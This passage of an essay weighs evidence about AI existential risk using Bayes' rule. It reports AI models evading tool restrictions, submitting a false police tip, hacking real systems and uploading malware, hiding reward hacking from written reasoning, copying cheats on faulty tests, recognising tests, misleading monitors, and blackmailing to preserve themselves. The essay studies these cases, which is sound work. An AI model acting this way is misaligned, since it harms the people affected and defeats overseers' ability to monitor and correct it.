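Emergent misalignment gives little support to either side of the scheming debate. If training picked goals at random, it would be surprising for training on insecure code to produce a recognisably nasty character. The result also counts against the idea that networks reliably generalise the way people want. It suggests that a network's behaviours are linked, so that changing one can change many others, and that developers may not know which behaviours are linked until they check.

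Two surprises don't show how often researchers are wrong. Measuring that would require predictions that researchers wrote down before many experiments, including the many that people forget because the results were as expected.

### Looking inside a trained network

If developers could inspect a finished network and see what training had produced, they might not need to predict it. This is the hope behind interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The most ambitious version aims to explain all of a network's workings.

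Two leading teams have moved away from that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully, which has proved difficult, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

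Part of the reason is urgency. Developers now monitor AI systems largely by reading the systems' output, including the reasoning written out before an answer. Lindsey expects this to become less reliable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

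Some partial methods work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another's internal activity in ordinary language, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the relevant information. During safety checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

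The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Researchers still disagree about how hard it would be to fully understand neural networks. Many came to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which would make individual neurons nearly impossible to interpret. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread early examples. In an old image network, almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, understanding what each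 neuron responds to is only a start on predicting what the whole network would do with an opportunity to take power.

These tools can change a risk estimate even without a general theory of deep learning. A method that reliably detected hidden aims would provide strong evidence about each system it examined. Current detectors are unreliable, so when they find no hidden aims, that is only modest evidence that the system is safe.

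### Theories nobody has thought of

So far we have been choosing between known possibilities, such as schemers and honest systems. The truth may instead be a possibility nobody has listed yet, which would fall under the catch-all hypothesis.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists should take very seriously the possibility that a theory no one has thought of fits the evidence equally well, because they have so often failed to think of the theory their successors came to accept. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Charles Darwin, for example, thought children resemble their parents because every part of a parent's body sends out tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because both had grown from the same inherited material. The evidence of the time fitted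 that idea just as well.

The study of AI risk has already been through one such change. Much of the early theory was about a system built around an explicit goal, which it would pursue by searching through possible plans. Few people expected the most capable AI systems of the 2020s to start out by learning to predict text. One forecaster who is uneasy about high estimates of doom thinks some of the old worries still apply to deep learning, but is not sure which ones or how strongly.

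Bayes' rule is of little help with the catch-all hypothesis, because "something else" does not imply a probability for any test result. Evidence can still shift belief between two listed theories, but it does not show how much belief unlisted theories should get.

### Which way does ignorance push?

Ignorance should move some estimates towards 50%, but not all of them. The forecaster just mentioned wrote that the higher a probability goes, the more unknown unknowns should pull it back towards the middle. The argument-error formula shows when this is true. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 40% chance that every theory on their list is wrong. The table shows their overall estimate if the listed theories imply an average risk of 10%, and if they imply 80%.

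| Risk if every listed theory is wrong | Estimate when listed theories imply 10% | Estimate when listed theories imply 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 48% |
| 10% | 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 26% | 68% |
| 90% | 42% | 84% |

Both estimates move towards 50% when the number in the first column is 50%. The lower estimate moves away from 50% when that number is 0.1%, and the higher estimate moves away from 50% when it is 90%. The forecaster's rule is therefore a claim about what happens if the known theories are all wrong, and it needs a separate argument.

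The economist Tyler Cowen thinks ignorance should make people less impressed by warnings of doom. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats existential catastrophe as a distant possibility, like every other specific scenario. He thinks nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the time of Gutenberg foresaw what the printing press would bring.

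Scott Alexander, a blogger who puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33%, accuses Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to infer that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could predict what it would do, but that would not be a reason to relax.

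Alexander looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and considers three. The first is that inventions have not killed humanity before, but this depends on the choice of reference class. The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes. The third is that people should assume there is no danger until somebody proves there is. Alexander says some doctors made this mistake early in the coronavirus pandemic, when they treated a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as reassuring.

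The charge is fair as far as the probability goes. If thirty of a hundred equally likely futures end in catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is 30%, even though each future has only a 1% chance. We can't infer how many futures end in catastrophe from Cowen's agnosticism about scenarios.

Cowen makes two other points that the objection does not refute. The first is that destruction is easier to imagine than a complicated future in which society keeps functioning, so people who argue about AI for a long time tend to become more pessimistic whether or not the danger is real. This is a good reason to discount a long list of disaster stories. The second is that the relative calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so refusing to develop AI would not preserve it. Someone could accept this argument about what to do and still put the probability of catastrophe at 30%. Cowen also supports AI safety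 research and has funded some of it.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty can also give inconsistent answers. He says that someone with no information about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%. But the aliens on the starship might mainly want to kill us, trade with us, or convert us to their religion. If we know nothing and give each of these 50%, the total is 150%. The rule gives consistent answers only if someone has already chosen which question to ask, and the principle of indifference has the same problem. Alexander does not rely on the rule for AI, since his 33% comes from thinking about the particular case.

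It is therefore useful to ask what would probably happen if all the current theories of AI risk were wrong. The answer depends partly on what those theories predict. A world in which they are all wrong is probably safer than average if most of them describe ways for AI to destroy humanity, and more dangerous than average if most of them give reasons to expect safety. Past surprises don't settle the question, because one of the two described above made AI more useful and the other showed a new way for it to go wrong.

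Another reason gaps in theory might raise the risk is that AI developers may make mistakes they cannot recognise, because they do not understand the systems they build. A passenger's ignorance of engineering does not make a bridge more likely to collapse, but the passenger has reason to worry if the engineers who built it did not understand it either.

People have often built and improved technology before they had a theory of how it worked. Steam engines were in use for more than a century before physicists worked out the principles of heat, and engineers improved their boilers by studying the ones that exploded. They could do this because each explosion did limited damage and the next boiler was much like the last. How much the lack of a theory of deep learning should add to the estimated risk of AI depends on whether early AI failures will also do limited damage and help engineers as much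 in predicting later ones.

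## How much do tests of today's AI models tell us about future ones?

AI developers learn mostly from tests on current models, but the systems they worry about do not exist yet. To estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from a test result, they have to make three inferences, each of which weakens the evidence: that the behaviour reflects a stable disposition rather than a quirk of the test, that more capable systems will share the disposition, and that those systems will then cause a catastrophe nobody manages to prevent.

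### From a test result to a catastrophe

Suppose researchers test a model for a flaw, such as a willingness to break rules to finish a task. The bad behaviour appears with probability 0.9 in models with the flaw and 0.3 in models without it, which might misbehave because the instructions are confusing. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, so seeing the behaviour triples the odds that the model has the flaw.

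Now call future AI "dangerous" if it would take power from people given the chance. Suppose current models have the flaw with probability 0.7 in worlds where future AI is dangerous and 0.4 in worlds where it is not. The behaviour can appear with or without the flaw, so both cases count:

P(behaviour | dangerous) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

P(behaviour | not dangerous) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54

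The ratio for future danger is 0.72 / 0.54, or only 1.33.

The last inference, from dangerous AI to catastrophe, weakens the evidence again, because people might contain a dangerous AI, and AI that is not dangerous in this sense could still cause a catastrophe if somebody misused it. Suppose a person gives future AI a 50% chance of being dangerous, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if the AI is dangerous and 10% if it is not. Their p(doom) is 25%, the same as the pessimist's in earlier examples. The table shows how the test result changes this person's beliefs.

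| Claim | Before the test | After the bad result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model has the flaw | 55% | 79% | 3 |
| Future AI is dangerous | 50% | 57% | 1.33 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 25% | 27% | 1.12 |

Repeating the test would not change this person's estimate much. Even if researchers proved that today's model had the flaw, p(doom) would rise only to 29%, and proof that the model lacked it would lower p(doom) only to 20%. The numbers are invented, but a similar limit applies whenever tests inform predictions only by showing whether current models have a flaw. Moving the estimate further would take evidence about whether flaws persist from one generation of models to the next, and about whether people could stop a dangerous system.

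### Claude on real websites

Some of the best recent evidence about dispositions comes from accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on the real internet: they exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

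In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On reaching a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police a tip about someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a separate case in which Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before that step.

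Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", according to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026). When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The company thinks clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures, but adds that real users also give vague instructions every day.

Someone worried about AI would have predicted such behaviour, on the theory that training AI systems to succeed at tasks makes them treat restrictions as obstacles. But someone who sees AI as a useful tool that sometimes misreads instructions would also have predicted that a model with a vague job and access to a form would submit a false tip. The workarounds fit the worried theory somewhat better, because a fee or an access token is a fairly clear sign to stop. Since the incidents are unsurprising under either theory,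 they favour the worried one by a likelihood ratio only a little above 1.

More serious incidents allow a better comparison. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

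Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python packages. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

The reassuring explanation is that the model was mistaken, which is roughly what Anthropic said in July. One way to test this is to restart the model from the middle of the incident with clearer evidence that the systems are real. A model that had made an honest mistake should then stop. In this test, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic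 concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Claude Opus 4.7 behaved more as the unworried theory predicts. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

The incidents do not fit the theory that the models were scheming. Anthropic found no sign that the models had aims beyond the exercise, worked with other AI systems or tried to hide what they had done. These cases therefore give little support to a high p(doom) that depends on hidden aims, and more to the fear that AI will do serious damage while pursuing an ordinary task.

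### How a penalty hid shortcuts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it does. A model is reward hacking when it takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

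Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

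Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, those left out of the reasoning roughly quadrupled, while those discussed openly in it fell by only about a tenth.

One pessimistic theory, that punishing visible misbehaviour teaches AI systems to hide it, predicted this outcome. The simplest optimistic theory, that developers can remove bad behaviour by penalising it wherever they see it, wrongly predicted that the shortcuts would decline along with the penalised words. More careful optimists could also have predicted the result, because the penalty applied to certain words, and a model can stop using words without intending to deceive. They could add that there is a known remedy, which is not to apply such penalties to the model's reasoning. Google's experiment was also a small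 run that did not contribute to any released model.

The result therefore gives little direct evidence about catastrophe. But it affects how much other evidence is worth, because written reasoning that shows no problems is less reassuring if training may have put pressure on it. Google therefore does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. More encouragingly, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

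### Cheating that spreads between agents

A single well-behaved agent may act differently in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents across six leading models. The agents solved programming problems that included a defective automatic test. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), they were instructed not to get around the test and were allowed to report it.

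| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record of teammates' work, in the first round | 33% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Only legitimate work by teammates | 4% |
| A new problem, after earlier seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| A new problem, after earlier seeing an empty record | 32% |

The difference between 94% and 4% is strong evidence that seeing an accepted cheat causes cheating. But the ratio of the two percentages, 23.5, is not a likelihood ratio for future danger. That would depend on how probable the same result is if future AI is safe, which Vaid's experiments could not measure.

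A reassuring explanation accounts for much of the result. Language models infer from examples what the people running a task want, so they take an accepted cheat as permission. This explanation works less well for cheats labeled as rejected, which most agents copied anyway. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, and 59 of 172 agents still cheated. The explanation could be revised to say that models imitate whatever examples they see, whether or not anyone approves. That may be right, but it is less reassuring, since it implies that catching a cheat does not stop others from copying it.

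The theory that capability brings a deep tendency to cheat also has a problem, because it implies that the most capable models should all cheat. Yet Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 spotted the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Warnings from honest agents also limited the spread of cheating in networks of 256 agents, though it still rose from 11% to 30% after Vaid planted a first case.

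Google DeepMind saw a similar mixture of cheating and reporting without planting a cheat. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that the company set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to fool the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Despite instructions not to cheat, 14% of the agents did, and about a quarter of the agents reported the cheating.

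A small test by one engineer shows how much the set-up matters. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a codebase and ran the programming tool Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied or removed the cheat, so the true copying rate is unlikely to be above about 1.5%. Mawer thinks cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work rather than through the code itself. Differences between models could also explain part of the gap between this result and the 94% cheating rate. Under either explanation, the 94% rate does not apply to AI agents in general.

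### The lesson of the talking apes

Critics of research on scheming have long objected to inferring a model's dispositions from its behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares the field with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and some researchers took this as a new compound word, but Washoe might just have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what the trainers had just signed.

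Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in studies of scheming: missing control conditions, vague theories, reliance on striking anecdotes, and the use of words such as "pretends" or "wants" that assume the conclusion. They argue that the evidence for scheming is often weaker than it sounds, not that scheming is impossible or that nobody should study it.

The worked example shows why studies need controls. The likelihood ratio depends on both the 0.9 and the 0.3, but a study that only counts how often a model misbehaves in a tempting scenario can estimate only the 0.9. Estimating the 0.3 requires a comparison with models that lack the flaw. If those models misbehaved just as often in that scenario, the result would not be evidence of the flaw, however disturbing the transcript.

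Loose definitions can also make evidence of scheming hard to interpret. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a model that received an unexpected response from a tool, broke an explicit rule and concealed this from the user. The essay counts this as "scheming-lite", which covers behaviour "consistent with" knowingly pursuing misaligned goals. Confusion and a habit of giving smooth answers could also explain much of this behaviour. However, both the rule and the concealment appeared in the model's reasoning, so an innocent mistake does not explain everything.

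Anthropic says it constructs tempting scenarios in its case studies to find concrete examples of threats that would otherwise remain abstract, so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards. This is a reasonable defense of the method, since one well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that models never do such things. But one case does not show how often models would do them in ordinary use, and much of the public argument about these studies comes from treating evidence that a behavior can occur as evidence of how often it does.

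Another reply is that some harmful actions matter whatever explains them. The malicious package on PyPI did the same damage whether or not Claude Mythos 5 "believed" anything. But the explanation still matters for predicting what the next model will do, because an honest mistake and a reckless disposition would lead to different forecasts.

Recent work also meets several of the objections. Vaid registered predictions in advance and changed only the label on a cheat, and Google included a comparison run without the penalty. Anthropic's experience supports the warning against reading too much into a model's words, though in this case the words were reassuring. In July, the company said its models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

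### When a model recognises the test

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a flaw if flawed models can recognise the test. In the worked example, a model with the flaw behaves well 10% of the time and a model without it 70% of the time, so good behaviour favours the absence of the flaw by a factor of 7. If a flawed model recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those, it behaves well 55% of the time, and the factor falls to about 1.3. Researchers cannot tell from a clean result alone which factor to use.

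Tests can also raise false alarms when a model recognizes them, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. When Anthropic recreated the Claude Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world. But it can't dismiss it, because Claude Mythos 5 had said the same about an environment that was real.

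Confident statements of this kind can mislead monitors as well as researchers. Anthropic tested whether AI monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. The monitors missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because its reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

Researchers can reduce the problem by monitoring real use, or by examining a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. They can also vary how real a situation seems and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But none of these methods can test a model that has a real chance to take over the world, which is the situation that matters most.

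### Do flaws carry over to stronger models?

Developers usually train a new model with methods similar to the last one's, which is some reason to expect similar flaws. But they also try to fix the flaws reported in the last model.

Blackmail is a flaw that developers seem to have fixed. In 2025, Anthropic found that leading models would sometimes resort to blackmail in invented scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the behaviour to internet stories about evil, self-interested AI, and that newer models no longer show it. If this is right, the blackmail came more from particular training data than from the models' being capable. Alternatively, the newer models may have learned only to avoid blackmail in scenarios like the famous ones. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with a new test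 that looks quite different from the original, but not by repeating the original.

In the replication of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally decreased across its released models, and that extra alignment training reduced it.

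These results favour the view that developers can correct flaws as they find them. But Claude Mythos 5 was an outlier that did worse, and nobody knew this before its release because the company had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A general downward trend therefore gives only moderate confidence about the next model. Far more capable systems might also have flaws that appear only with new abilities, or that developers would fail to detect.

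In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its models from that summer did not pose a significant risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. The argument covered only those models, so newer ones need new arguments. The same caution should apply to alarming findings, which people more readily treat as facts about AI in general.

A flaw can persist without leading to catastrophe. The cybersecurity incidents happened with the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic found that filters on a released model would have blocked the three main incidents. Such filters are a good reason to expect fewer accidents with today's systems, but a weaker reason to expect fewer with a system that can get around them.

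### What wide use shows

Hundreds of millions of people use AI every week. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence of safety. The everyday behaviour of so many systems is more informative, because some theories of catastrophic AI risk implied that AI would misbehave often and openly long before it became powerful.

Monitoring suggests that serious misbehaviour is rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. The monitors found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. These rates count against the theory that capable AI systems are constantly trying to escape. They hardly affect the theories that a scheming system would wait for a good opportunity or that a reckless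 one would do harm only in unusual circumstances.

The search for cybersecurity incidents illustrates the second possibility. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. Yet Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved about 80% of the time in a test that recreated the circumstances. The rates differ so much because hardly any of the scanned transcripts combined a difficult hacking task with an accidental connection to the internet. A very low rate in ordinary use therefore doesn't show that a model would almost never do harm, since it may rarely get the chance.

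Ignoring the good behaviour altogether would still be inconsistent. Carlsmith recalls a worried researcher saying that they would accept experiments as grounds for concern, but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort. This violates Bayes' rule, because if misbehaviour would raise someone's estimate of the risk, its absence must lower that estimate, though perhaps by very little.

### Should people who expect to worry later worry now?

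Many people become more worried about AI each time they try a better model. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Carlsmith argued that this is often a mistake, because the improvement was predictable. A person who already expects to see impressive AI and be alarmed by it has a reason to be more alarmed today.

He gives the example of someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". If they would put the risk of doom at 50% after seeing such a model and 10% otherwise, their estimate now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Someone who accepts those numbers but says 10% because GPT-6 still feels remote is contradicting themselves.

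A person's estimate today must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later. So nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their estimate will grow *x* times larger. Suppose someone's estimate is 1%, but they see a 20% chance that it will be 10% in a few years. That possibility alone contributes 2 percentage points to the average, so 1% is too low. The limit is very strict for tiny estimates. Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, which allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%.

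Carlsmith applied the rule to his own report. His estimate of a 5% risk by 2070 assumed a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would become possible by then, which implied a risk of less than 8% if they did. When he imagined facing machines that outperformed people at science and strategy, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant.

The rule allows people to predict which way their estimate will probably move. Suppose you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. The missing sign alone would not justify a jump to 50%. Somebody who thinks that AGI is likely and probably survivable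 is in the same position, and can expect to become slightly more worried as it approaches.

The argument also depends on trusting one's future self. Someone who knows that their fear of flying will make them overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane should not raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith tends to trust his later self about AI because that self will have more data, but he calls this a judgement. If a person expects to be more frightened only because AI will feel more vivid, their fear is not new evidence about the risk.

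People also shouldn't stick to an old estimate just to be consistent. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it, though by his own rule that should have had less than a 50% chance of happening. He thinks the best response may just be to say "oops", since an estimate someone made up quickly doesn't come with carefully considered expectations about every future piece of evidence. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%, but should still be ready to admit a mistake if hopeful evidence appears.

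The person in the worked example can check their reaction this way. Before the test, they should have given the bad result a 63% chance. A bad result raises their p(doom) from 25% to 27%, and a good one would have lowered it to about 21%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average out to 25%. If they feel after the bad result that 50% is right, they should look for something in the result that they had not expected. If they find nothing, one of their two estimates is wrong, but they cannot determine which from the test.

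## How should an argument that cannot yet be tested be weighed?

Tests of today's models rarely justify moving p(doom) by more than a few percentage points, so a very high estimate has to rest mostly on theoretical arguments. The best-known recent one is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Critics complain that nobody could ever prove the argument wrong. This complaint can mean three things, and only one is a reason to give the argument a lower probability.

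### What Yudkowsky and Soares argue

S.K., a LessWrong user who defends the book, summarises it chapter by chapter. According to this summary, humans owe their special power to intelligence, and a machine could become better at steering the world without resembling a human at all. Developers train AI systems but understand very little of what happens inside them, and the resulting aims only loosely match the intended ones. A superintelligence with such aims would have no reason to help humanity flourish, would come into conflict with people, and would win.

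Yudkowsky and Soares mainly compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection shaped early humans to pass on their genes, and they did so fairly well, but their descendants invented birth control and birth rates fell sharply. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar gap between how AI systems behave in training and how they behave once they have more power. They also think engineers will get only one try, because people can survive a weak AI's mistakes, but once AI is strong enough to kill everyone, safety methods that nobody could test at that level have to work the first time.

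The authors don't claim to know how AI would kill everyone. They are confident only about the outcome. One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI called Sable, but *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says the story "isn't a prediction". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their comparison with an ice cube in hot water, which everybody knows will melt even though nobody can work out where each molecule will go.

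### The charge from Mechanize

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say the book's method is closer to theology than to science. They founded the AI company Mechanize and wrote the essay to answer critics who say their work will destroy the world.

The critics want a theory that has passed some test on earlier systems, though they agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. A theory of deep learning that makes predictions only about future superintelligence is, in their words, "functionally unfalsifiable". They note that Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter on AI's aims has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real models. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easily developers would get them to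 behave in a friendly way, and afterwards said that their theory had been compatible with both.

Barnett and colleagues also think the argument is wrong. Evolution can shape behaviour only through genes, which do not carry what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly, so they compare it to learning in a brain. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will predictably condemn it too. S.K. replies that societies which condemned extramarital sex did not get rid of it. Direct control over the weights also does not determine which solution training will find when many fit the data.

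As for the single try, they see no sharp line between an AI too weak to resist and one that can kill everybody. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They expect AI to spend time in that middle range, where developers can watch it fail and correct it. They say OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it.

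These objections are hard to reconcile with the charge in the essay's title. If facts about gradient descent and about past fixes count against the book's argument, then the argument contains claims that facts can support or undermine.

### Three meanings of "unfalsifiable"

People who call a theory untestable sometimes mean that it rules out nothing. Yudkowsky himself criticized such theories years ago in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, which tells readers to ask what a belief does not allow to happen. The essay says a belief "floats" if it allows anything to happen.

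Under Bayes' rule, a theory that people have stretched to cover every possible result loses ground to rivals that make more specific predictions and turn out to be right. The probabilities a theory assigns to the possible results must add up to 100%. If there are ten possible results and the theory gives each of them 10%, while a rival gave 50% to the one that happened, the odds shift toward the rival by a factor of five.

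Some theories make strong predictions, but only about circumstances that have not arisen. For example, the claim that any superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone would be false if one such system left people alive. Nobody can test the claim yet, but that is not evidence against it, so its estimated probability should still depend on the prior and the arguments. People lack the usual grounds for near certainty, though, because most theories that deserve 99% confidence have passed many tests they could have failed.

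In the remaining case, two theories make the same predictions about everything people can observe for now. Defenders of the book often say that falsifiability in this sense is a relation between theories. If the theory that AI has good aims and the theory that it has hidden bad ones both predict friendly chatbots, then friendly chatbots can't favour either theory over the other. Yudkowsky's old warnings that powerful AI was coming set him apart from people who thought it impossible, but not from Barnett and colleagues, who also expect AI that can sometimes resist human control.

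The table shows what happens when a third theory is in play. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Before | Chance of good everyday behaviour under this theory | After seeing good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training produces good aims | 50% | 90% | 64% |
| Training produces bad aims that stay hidden until AI is powerful | 25% | 90% | 32% |
| Training produces bad aims that show early | 25% | 10% | 4% |

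After good behaviour, the first theory is still twice as probable as the second, but the total probability of bad aims falls from 50% to 36% because the third theory has lost most of its probability. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that years of mostly friendly AI should lower the estimate, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that those years do not refute the version with hidden aims. Somebody who used to expect open misbehaviour and now expects hidden aims can't move the third theory's original 25% over to the second.

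### Are the six cases alien or human?

The nearest thing to a test from Yudkowsky and Soares is in the book's online supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* It lists six worrying cases:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, blackmailed people and tried to write malware that copies itself.
- Several models chose to let a person die in an invented scenario in order to preserve themselves.
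- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered its users to an extreme degree after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users into delusion, psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the list looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and quite unlike what people should see if it were easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on it is recognisably human, and point out that Hitler was a real person. They think the list fits a theory of "human drives" better and so supports the opposite conclusion.

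S.K. gives the example of GPT-4o, which developed a persona with no obvious human model that was obsessed with spirals, and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also argues that nobody had to trick Grok into playing a Nazi. The instruction that allegedly set it off was only to not shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, and almost no ordinary person would respond to that the way Grok did. The supplement has other odd examples, such as a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them.

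The blackmail case shows how little can be concluded from the two labels. In one comparison in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96% of the time. Anthropic traced this behaviour to internet stories about evil AI. It came from human writing, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but the model picked up people's idea of a hostile machine.

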